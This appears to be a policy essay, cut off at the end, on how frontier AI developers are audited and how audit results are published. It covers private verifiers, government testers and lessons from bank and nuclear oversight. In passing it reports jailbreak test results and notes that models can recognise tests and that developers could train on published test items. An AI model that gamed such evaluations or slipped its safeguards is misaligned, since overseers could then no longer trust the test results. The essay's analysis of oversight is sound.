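The expert report that Newsom commissioned proposes to change this. The state would set minimum standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests and keep assessing large developers. The IVOs must give regulators their findings without redactions. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the report's title as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* and its date as November 16. Newsom presented the 85-page plan in Washington two days later. According to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), it focuses partly on making sure that audits assess risk accurately and are not just regulatory theater.

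The report recommends only that California "consider" having state officials assign evaluations, according to CalMatters. It is firmer about licensing auditors and revoking the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that assignment should come first, because Gujarat's audits were nearly worthless under a system close to licensing without assignment or back-checks.

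Developers would apparently keep paying auditors, because the report proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. Such a surcharge would penalize thorough audits. At 10%, a developer that bought a $10 million audit would owe the state $1 million, while one that bought a superficial $1 million audit would owe $100,000. California could avoid this by charging all large developers a fixed levy and paying the auditors itself. Even at $10 million each, the audits would cost less than 1% of the yearly revenue of any company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

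Under the report's proposal, according to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they were complying. That could make up for some of this, because a timid auditor with too little evidence would find it easier to withhold a pass if it didn't have to prove that the developer was unsafe. None of this is law, and California's legislators could not propose bills to enact it before they returned on December 7.

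### Whether auditors should compete

The FRONTIER Act and the California laws draw on a proposal for "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in 2023. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licenses.

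Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, makes a similar case for the federal bill in *Fathom Applauds Introduction of the FRONTIER Act*. Like King, Fathom opposes writing testing methods into a statute. Competing verifiers would instead keep improving how they check whether developers' measures are adequate, and the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work did "not hold up in the field". Fathom says it takes no money from AI companies.

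Competition also matters in a field this small because a regulator can credibly threaten to close down a bad auditor only if others can take over its clients. Scholl notes that after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed because of its work for Enron, governments avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few were left. He also mentions that an accounting firm that had audited FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

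But Scholl thinks that a market of verifiers would reward quick, cheap audits, because developers want those, and a verifier that did more than the government's minimum would lose clients. In some markets customers would insist on a stricter check, as people buying a building might do to reduce the risk of fire. AI customers may care less, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Some might see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

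Scholl also objects that Fathom's version is weaker than Hadfield and Clark's, in which a private regulator could punish a developer without losing it as a client. As he describes Fathom's version, a verifier's main sanction is refusing certification, which also cuts off its own income from the developer. His criticism is fair, but the power to impose fines wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because a developer could still move to a regulator that seldom imposed them.

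Fathom's best reply is that its verifiers, unlike the rating agencies, would be held accountable for real-world outcomes. But a verifier could pass inadequate developers for many years before a catastrophe exposed it. Mortgages default often enough for investors to discover bad ratings eventually, and even that took too long. Regulators could revoke a verifier's license much sooner if they back-checked its audits and acted on what they found, but then the back-checks would provide most of the accountability that Fathom expects from outcomes.

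The obvious remedy is to assign verifiers to developers at random. Reformers suggested this for credit ratings, Scholl notes, but he argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verification. He is right if every verifier gets the same share of the work and the same fee however well it performs. A state could instead give more assignments to verifiers that did better in back-checks. For example, the most accurate of three verifiers could have a 50% chance of getting each audit, and the other two 25% each. Verifiers would still compete, but for the state's approval instead of the developers'. Hadfield may be open to something like this, since Random Lengths News lists her among the four outside experts who advised on the California report, which left state assignment open as an option.

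If the state assigned auditors, officials could send a harsh one to a company they disliked or a mild one to a political donor. Scholl doubts that technical findings can be kept apart from politics at all, and points out that the evidence for vaccines hasn't protected them from political attack. A public lottery with fixed odds would leave officials less room for favouritism than choosing auditors by hand, but they would still decide who could enter and how to score the back-checks. To do either competently, the state would need staff who could test AI models themselves.

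## When the government does the examining

A government with staff able to test AI models might examine developers itself, as governments already do with banks and nuclear plants. Britain, the United States and the European Union all have offices for testing or investigating frontier models.

### What a public examiner has that a private one lacks

A government examiner doesn't risk losing a developer's business by being strict, because the developer can't choose a different one. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that disliked its IVO could hire another. The ability to switch examiners matters more than who pays them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but a plant owner still can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

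A government can also give its examiners the power to demand evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which weeks METR's investigators could review. An official with that power could have demanded the logs of earlier incidents. The official would have had more reason to trust OpenAI's answers, because knowingly lying to a US federal agency about a material fact is a crime.

Some of the relevant evidence is secret. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to steal model weights and how, and government weapons scientists know which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest. A private auditor without that knowledge could test a model on the easy steps and miss that it helps with the hard ones.

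One government office can also run the same tests on every developer's models, which makes it much easier to tell safe developers from unsafe ones than when several auditors each use their own methods.

### What can go wrong

Few governments have enough people who can do this work. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, cites this shortage as a reason to use private verifiers. thezvi quotes her in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* as writing that the federal government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience.

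A government examiner is free of commercial pressure but faces political pressure, which can make it too lenient or too harsh. Officials may want to protect a national industry or punish a company that has quarrelled with the president. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use its new role against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply chain risk.

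Officials also have a duty to keep the public calm, which can conflict with reporting bad news. A bank supervisor who announces that a bank is weak may cause a run that makes it fail, so US supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI, because customers who abandon a developer after a bad report reduce its revenue but don't make its models more dangerous. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, which is a good reason to delay releasing those details but not to hide that the developer failed a test.

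### What the existing offices test and publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before their release, under voluntary agreements with developers. When it first published results, in May 2024, it reported that all five models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It identified the models only by colour names, so readers couldn't tell which companies had made them.

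AISI has since published results under the models' real names, and one of these distinguished Anthropic's best model from OpenAI's. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack within weeks.

The result concerns the models' abilities, so it doesn't show which developer was safer. A model that can break into a corporate network is more dangerous without safeguards, but Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic had given the model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. To compare the two companies, an outsider would also need to know how well each one's safeguards worked and who could use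 each model.

AISI also tests safeguards, but the public often learns about this work from the developers' own documents. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. Counting these vulnerabilities would be a poor way to rank the two companies, because the count depends on how long the testers looked and on what each developer chose to include.

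The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of Washington's strongest technical talent, but that AISI has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. No law obliges developers or other agencies to act on CAISI's findings.

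CAISI has shown that a government can publish a comparison of safeguards. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A gap that large is strong evidence about safeguards. But the result favoured American companies over a foreign rival, so it was politically easy to publish. A report that ranked OpenAI against xAI would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

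In Brussels, the AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", and the Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information from the provider;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code;
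- require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the European Commission imposes.

These powers are only months old, so no one can yet estimate how often the Office would miss an unsafe developer. The act's article on evaluations does not require anyone to publish the results. The Office could therefore ask a developer for records, find a problem and have it fixed without the public hearing about it. That would be useful discipline for the developer, but it would not help anyone compare developers.

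| Examiner | Can it compel a developer to provide evidence? | Can it keep a model off the market? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No | Some results for named models |
| CAISI | No | No | No new assessments since June 2026 |
| US programme under the June 2026 order | No | Not under the order | Neither criteria nor results |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish evaluations |

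### The American programme of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a new testing programme. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
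3. Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together.

Even if officials published every result, the public would mostly learn which models were good at hacking. The benchmark measures a model's capabilities, and the order doesn't direct officials to judge whether the developer has adequate safeguards or follows its own framework. The order also doesn't mention biological weapons or models that evade their developers' control.

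The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. But within weeks, before the voluntary framework existed, the government had restricted two developers' best models.

The first restriction came on June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the department sent the letter. The department acted under export-control powers, not under the new programme. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

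The government did not publish its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders had only its account to assess.

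On June 30 the department lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic said it had added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government forced the model offline, so CAISI's finding can't explain both the ban and its end. Transformer reports that CAISI tested the model days before the ban, but that its work seems to have had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over.

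On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the request for a limited release came from two White House offices, which wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. OpenAI called the arrangement a limited preview and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Critics objected that there were no published criteria and no way to appeal, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The government later approved a broader release.

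Ball thought the secrecy hid an absence of standards. He wrote in June that the administration didn't seem to know what a company must do to win approval for a broad release. Officials finished the voluntary framework by August 1, but the White House kept it private. An official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* on the Croatian news site tportal. Reports conflict about who saw the framework in advance. tportal, relaying Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that all three were still waiting for details on the day of the briefing.

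CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that, under the finished programme, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its newer model Astra and found the review "productive", but that doesn't show whether the result was good or bad.

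The administration had also stopped the publications that might have filled the gap. In June, officials told CAISI to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Five months later, CAISI still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had removed CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

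### What outsiders could infer from the restrictions

The restrictions were evidence that some officials thought these models were unusually good at cyberattacks. They were very weak evidence about which developer was safer, because the government restricted both leading companies within two weeks, using different powers and without stating its criteria.

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration makes its case even harder to interpret. To use invented numbers, suppose that outsiders again think 40% of developers have inadequate safeguards. Suppose also that when a company is on good terms with the government, officials restrict its model 50% of the time if its safeguards are inadequate and 10% of the time if they are adequate. A restriction should then raise outsiders' estimate of the probability that the company's safeguards are inadequate from 40% to 77%. If officials dislike the company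 and the rates are 60% and 40%, a restriction should raise the estimate only to 50%. The public therefore needs to see an examiner's reasons to tell how much a decision was based on technical grounds.

Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a milder reading. It argues that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the programme is mainly meant to give officials early notice of what is coming. This may be right, and early notice could help national defence. But if it is right, the public should not be reassured when a model completes the process.

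The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the programme because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also recommends publishing the criteria for trusted partners. These changes are sensible, and the research centres would ease the shortage of expertise. But federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would do less to reduce political pressure.

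### When two governments examine the same bank

American banking offers unusually good evidence on whether a public examiner's verdict depends on who employs the examiner. Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule the banks can't choose. Both supervisors use the same scale, CAMELS, which rates matters such as capital, management and liquidity (how easily a bank can pay out cash) from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

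Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Because federal and state examiners took turns examining the same banks, differences in bank quality alone couldn't explain a lasting difference between their ratings. Federal examiners were systematically tougher. They downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks under federal examiners.

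The federal examiners' toughness seems to have been warranted. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. If the federal examiners had merely been pessimistic, leniency shouldn't have been associated with worse outcomes.

Agarwal and his colleagues found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Differences in leniency were related to how much weight regulators gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. A state official may hesitate to downgrade a bank that lends to half the businesses in a struggling county, even if the official wants nothing from the bank.

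California could face the same temptation with AI, because several of the largest developers are based there and pay a lot of tax. Federal officials are also in much the same position towards AI developers as state examiners are towards local banks, because the June order makes American AI leadership an aim of federal policy.

Governments could also adopt the rotation used in bank supervision. AISI and CAISI could take turns running the same tests on the same developers, and compare their reasons whenever their verdicts differed. Bank supervisors' disagreements stayed private because CAMELS ratings are confidential. Outsiders could learn from the AI comparison only if the testers published their results.

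### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining about a third of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining was not designed to do this. There was no accident, but the inspection system had failed badly.

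The NRC publishes colour-coded ratings of every plant, and Davis-Besse's had been green, the best colour. Outsiders could also read an August 2001 bulletin in which the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. They didn't know that in November NRC staff had drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection.

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, objected to an early shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to spare the company financial harm, though the agency's chairman disputed that. If the inspector general was right, a regulator with full legal power to close a plant acted much like an auditor protecting a client.

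The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) why the ratings had not reflected the problem. Inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized their importance or fully reported them. The NRC knew that such reactors could crack and corrode but didn't consider this an immediate concern. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information about its past inspections of the lid.

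The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It therefore collected less of the evidence that could have changed its opinion. A government examiner of AI developers could easily do the same with a developer known for its detailed framework and talented safety staff. The examiner would do better to choose some inspections at random, whatever the developer's reputation.

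The ratings also relied heavily on figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which can stay low while a hidden part corrodes. Counts of reported safety incidents at an AI developer would have the same weakness. Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' chats led to no reported incident for eleven months.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. As a California-chartered member of the Federal Reserve System, the bank had both a state and a federal supervisor, but neither prevented the failure.

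Examiners knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021, examiners had found serious weaknesses in how the bank planned for a loss of deposits. The bank had also broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

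Even so, supervisors rated the bank satisfactory overall until the summer of 2022. When the bank failed, they still rated its management of interest-rate risk as satisfactory, although they planned to lower that rating.

The public couldn't see the ratings or the findings, but it could read the bank's accounts. The annual report for 2022 showed that the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, and that shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. An investor would have learned more about the danger by comparing those two figures than by seeing the satisfactory rating for interest-rate risk.

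The Federal Reserve's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank's assets had tripled in two years, which moved it into a group of larger banks with a new team of supervisors and stricter rules that took effect slowly. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. When they found weaknesses, they gave the bank time to fix them, but it failed before it had fixed them.

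Requiring more proof protects companies from careless or politically motivated officials, and after the Fable 5 episode AI developers have good reason to want that protection. But it also delays unfavorable verdicts, and the delay matters more when the company being examined changes quickly. Sixteen months passed between the findings of late 2021 and the bank's collapse. An AI developer with a major release about every 110 days would release four or five models in that time.

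## How audit results are published

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require publication of AI audits, but they let the developer edit the report first. The rules on bank supervisors' ratings do not require publication.

### From the auditor's signature to the developer's website

In Illinois, an audit report will go through four steps:

1. The lead auditor signs the report and gives it to the developer. The auditor has no duty to send it to anyone else.
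2. The developer removes what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes the redacted version on its website along with a high-level summary of the findings. It also sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
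4. The developer keeps the full text for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

Illinois state officials who ask to see the audit report get it "with redactions". The General Assembly also exempted any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from its freedom of information law, so it evidently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps in a lawsuit. But officials have no routine right to the full text, so one who suspected a developer of redacting too much would usually have to rely on the redacted version.

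The auditor would know what was missing but might not be allowed to tell anyone. A developer may impose confidentiality requirements on its auditor and stop it from copying or keeping documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to prepare these restrictions well in advance and put them in the auditor's contract.

The developer writes the summary, and the auditor doesn't have to approve it. The law's ban on misleading statements gives readers some protection against a summary that contradicts the report. Developers can also be fined for failing to publish required documents, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

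The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, but the law doesn't specify when a draft becomes a report. Letting a developer comment on drafts is often useful, as it was when METR first reviewed Anthropic. But a developer could also use the drafting period to persuade its auditor to drop a finding, and readers wouldn't know. Lawmakers could require the auditor to list any finding it dropped or softened after the developer's comments and explain why.

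### What the federal bill changes

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives has a very similar procedure for its compliance audit, but it gives officials much more information from the adequacy assessment of the largest developers.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full report first | Developer | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary, at the same time |
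| Who else can get the full report | No official has a routine right to it | Under Secretary, if the developer redacts anything | US attorney general, on request |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy |
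| What the public gets within 30 days | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| How officials can dispute a redaction | Only by going to court | Only by going to court | They can ask the Under Secretary to review it |

The bill seems inconsistent about how much of the compliance audit the Under Secretary can see. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. If the second clause prevails, at least one official will be able to read the parts withheld from the public.

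Allowing developers to redact information about their risk-prevention mechanisms is risky, because those mechanisms are most of what an auditor examines. Some redaction is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a filter works could help people get around it. But a company could also redact, on the same grounds, the fact that the filter was off for eleven months, which is of no use to an attacker once the filter is back on. The bill limits redactions in adequacy assessments to what is "reasonably necessary", but sets no such limit for compliance audits.

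The public may also never see an IVO's opinion on whether a developer has responded adequately to its criticisms. The IVO gives that opinion to the developer, which passes it to the Under Secretary, but the bill's publication clause covers only the regular assessment reports. Readers could therefore learn that an IVO had found failures but not whether it was satisfied with the repairs. A developer would probably choose to publish a favourable opinion, so failure to publish the opinion is a reason for suspicion.

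The publication rules have a worse gap when an IVO changes a finding. The IVO must promptly report the change to the Under Secretary and the developer, but the publication clause doesn't cover this supplemental report. The old finding could stay on the developer's website until the next regular assessment, up to six months later, and the public would keep relying on a conclusion the IVO had withdrawn.

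Lawmakers could easily close both gaps by adding opinions and supplemental reports to the publication clause, and they have time to do so because Trahan is still rewriting the bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Whether a reader could rank two developers

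Suppose two developers publish these summaries under the Illinois law:

- Developer A: "The auditor found that we substantially complied with Section 10. It identified one material deviation, concerning tests before deployment, and made four recommendations. We have carried out all four."
- Developer B: "The auditor found that we substantially complied with Section 10. It identified one material deviation, concerning access to model weights, and made four recommendations. We have carried out all four."

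According to the full reports, Developer A promised to finish a test for biological-weapons risks before releasing its model but finished it two days after, and the model turned out to have no dangerous ability. Developer B let 300 contractors copy its model weights for seven months. Developer B's lapse was far more serious, but a reader of the summaries couldn't know that and might even guess the opposite.

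The redacted reports might omit the facts readers need to compare developers, even if the developers redact in good faith. For example, Developer A could remove the description of its test to protect public safety, and Developer B could remove the details of who had access, to protect its cybersecurity.

Some useful material would probably remain, because the Illinois report has to describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed. Readers might learn that one developer's auditor had inspected access logs while the other's had mostly read policies. They could also distinguish between the developers if one was found not to have substantially complied. But both will probably get the same favourable verdict in most cases, and readers will then often have no good way to rank them.

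Regulators could make published audit results more informative without revealing secrets by requiring each auditor to state how long every material deviation lasted, roughly how many people or systems it affected, and who discovered it. Developer B's report could then mention a seven-month lapse involving hundreds of people without explaining how to break in.

### Pass marks and grades

A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide differences between developers even when nobody redacts anything. Suppose a regulator runs the same test on four developers, whose safeguards block 99%, 91%, 89% and 60% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If the pass mark is 90%, the first two developers pass and the other two fail, although the second lets through nine times as many attempts as the first.

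Letter grades would separate the developers somewhat better, but they have the same problem at each boundary. Exact scores avoid this, though readers may take small differences too seriously. If the regulator made only 100 attempts against each developer, the gap between 91% and 89% could easily be due to chance. The best format would be the score with its margin of error, plus a pass mark for people who want a simple answer.

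The best-known evidence that a simple grade can change behavior comes from restaurant hygiene inspections. Los Angeles County already inspected restaurants and scored them out of 100, so the main change in 1998 was how customers learned the results. Restaurants now had to display a card in their windows with an A for 90 or above, a B for the 80s or a C for the 70s.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that after the cards appeared, inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain the drop in admissions, so restaurants must have become cleaner. If they were right, publishing results in a more visible form was enough to make people safer.

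The finding about illness didn't hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reanalyzed it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors had to report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The researchers found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading.

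Ho and his coauthors didn't show that the cards had no effect on restaurants or customers. But without a fall in illness, the higher scores are much weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors may have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. An inspector who takes a point off a restaurant at 90 lowers its grade to a B, which the owner has to put in the window. An AI auditor would feel the same pressure to be generous near a pass mark, and would feel it more if the developer was paying for the audit.

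### Standard opinions

Financial auditors express their conclusions in standard wording. They give a "clean" opinion if the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects, a qualified opinion if there is a limited problem, and an adverse opinion if the accounts as a whole are misleading. If they couldn't get enough evidence, they disclaim an opinion.

Standard wording makes the auditor's conclusion clear, but it rarely helps investors choose between companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so almost every listed company has a clean one. The opinion is mainly a condition of being listed, but it may still be worth having, because an auditor can demand corrections before signing.

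The Illinois finding that a developer has "substantially complied" could easily work the same way. If so, presenting it to the public as a safety rating would be a mistake.

AI auditors should adopt a standard disclaimer for cases where they can't reach a conclusion. They will sometimes need it, because models can recognize tests and developers control the records. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to describe any limits on its access or its ability to assess the developer, but that description could be on page 60 of a report whose summary sounds favourable. A disclaimer would put those limits in the verdict, so a developer couldn't leave them out of the summary without misleading people.

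### Longer reports

Accounting regulators have tried to address uninformative verdicts by making auditors write more. Since 2013, auditors of many listed companies in the UK have had to describe the main risks of serious errors in the accounts, the scope of the audit, and how large an error would have to be to matter. In 2019, auditors in the United States began describing "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that required especially difficult judgments.

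Investors seem to have learned little from either change. In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) found no significant change in how investors reacted when reports came out, in audit quality or in audit fees. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about investors. But they also found that companies rewrote the notes in their accounts that auditors referred to, so the longer reports may have improved what companies disclosed.

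Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) offer an explanation in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* British investors already knew about most of the risks that auditors described, because the companies had disclosed them earlier. For example, shareholders in an oil company learn nothing new from an auditor's detailed account of how hard it is to value an oil field.

This explanation gives some hope that detailed AI audits can be informative, because outsiders know far less about an AI developer's safeguards than investors know about a listed company's finances. METR's review of Anthropic's employee survey was informative because METR had read private correspondence about the answers. Readers would have learned nothing new from a report that paraphrased the system card, however long it was. Regulators could check whether AI audit reports are worth reading by counting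 the findings that the developer hadn't already published.

Detailed reports also need readers. Investment analysts are paid to read company accounts, and they can ignore most of the text and still notice an unusual sentence. AI audits will have a smaller audience, mainly researchers, journalists, insurers and large customers. If auditors used the same headings and measurements for every developer, these readers could compare the reports without learning each auditor's terms.

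### Raw data

Publishing the evidence itself would let outsiders check the auditor as well as the developer. In the restaurant studies, for example, Ho and his coauthors could correct the 20% figure because they could get hospital records and compare Los Angeles with its neighbours. If Los Angeles County had published only its own favourable conclusion, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

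An AI auditor could publish how many times it tried to break each safeguard, how many attempts succeeded, and how much time and computing power it used. Publishing everything would be reckless, because successful requests for weapons advice would show people how to misuse the model. A developer could also train its next model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident, and that model would then do well on the test whether or not it was safe. A reasonable compromise is to publish the totals and let a few approved researchers examine the rest.

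### Publishing later, or only if nothing improves

Delaying publication can protect information that is dangerous only for a while. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, delay instead gives accounting firms a reason to fix their own quality controls. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a firm, it publishes the faults it found in individual audits, without naming the clients. It publishes its criticisms of the firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

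A firm therefore has a strong reason to fix the problems if publication would hurt it, and some evidence suggests that it would. Albert Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that accounting firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of their quality controls.

The drawback is that clients can't tell a firm that never had a problem from one that fixed a serious problem in the eleventh month. Suppose the same rule applied to five AI developers, and an auditor found serious weaknesses at two of them. If both fixed the weaknesses in time, the public would see nothing about any of the five. That could be good for safety, but outsiders wouldn't know which developers had needed correcting, or how often this happened.

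Even published criticisms can be old. The board first published its criticisms of quality controls at one of the four largest accounting firms in October 2011, when it released part of a May 2008 report on Deloitte. At the current pace of AI releases, a developer could release three major models during a 12-month grace period alone.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, has a better rule for AI developers to copy. It normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details if the company misses the deadline. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes the details anyway, so the flaw still goes on the company's record.

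An AI audit law could do the same with most findings. The auditor would immediately announce that it had found a serious problem and how severe it was, then publish the details once the developer had fixed the problem or the deadline had passed. Some flaws, such as a general method for getting weapons advice out of many models, might need a longer delay because the developer couldn't fix them in 90 days.

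### When full publication can do harm

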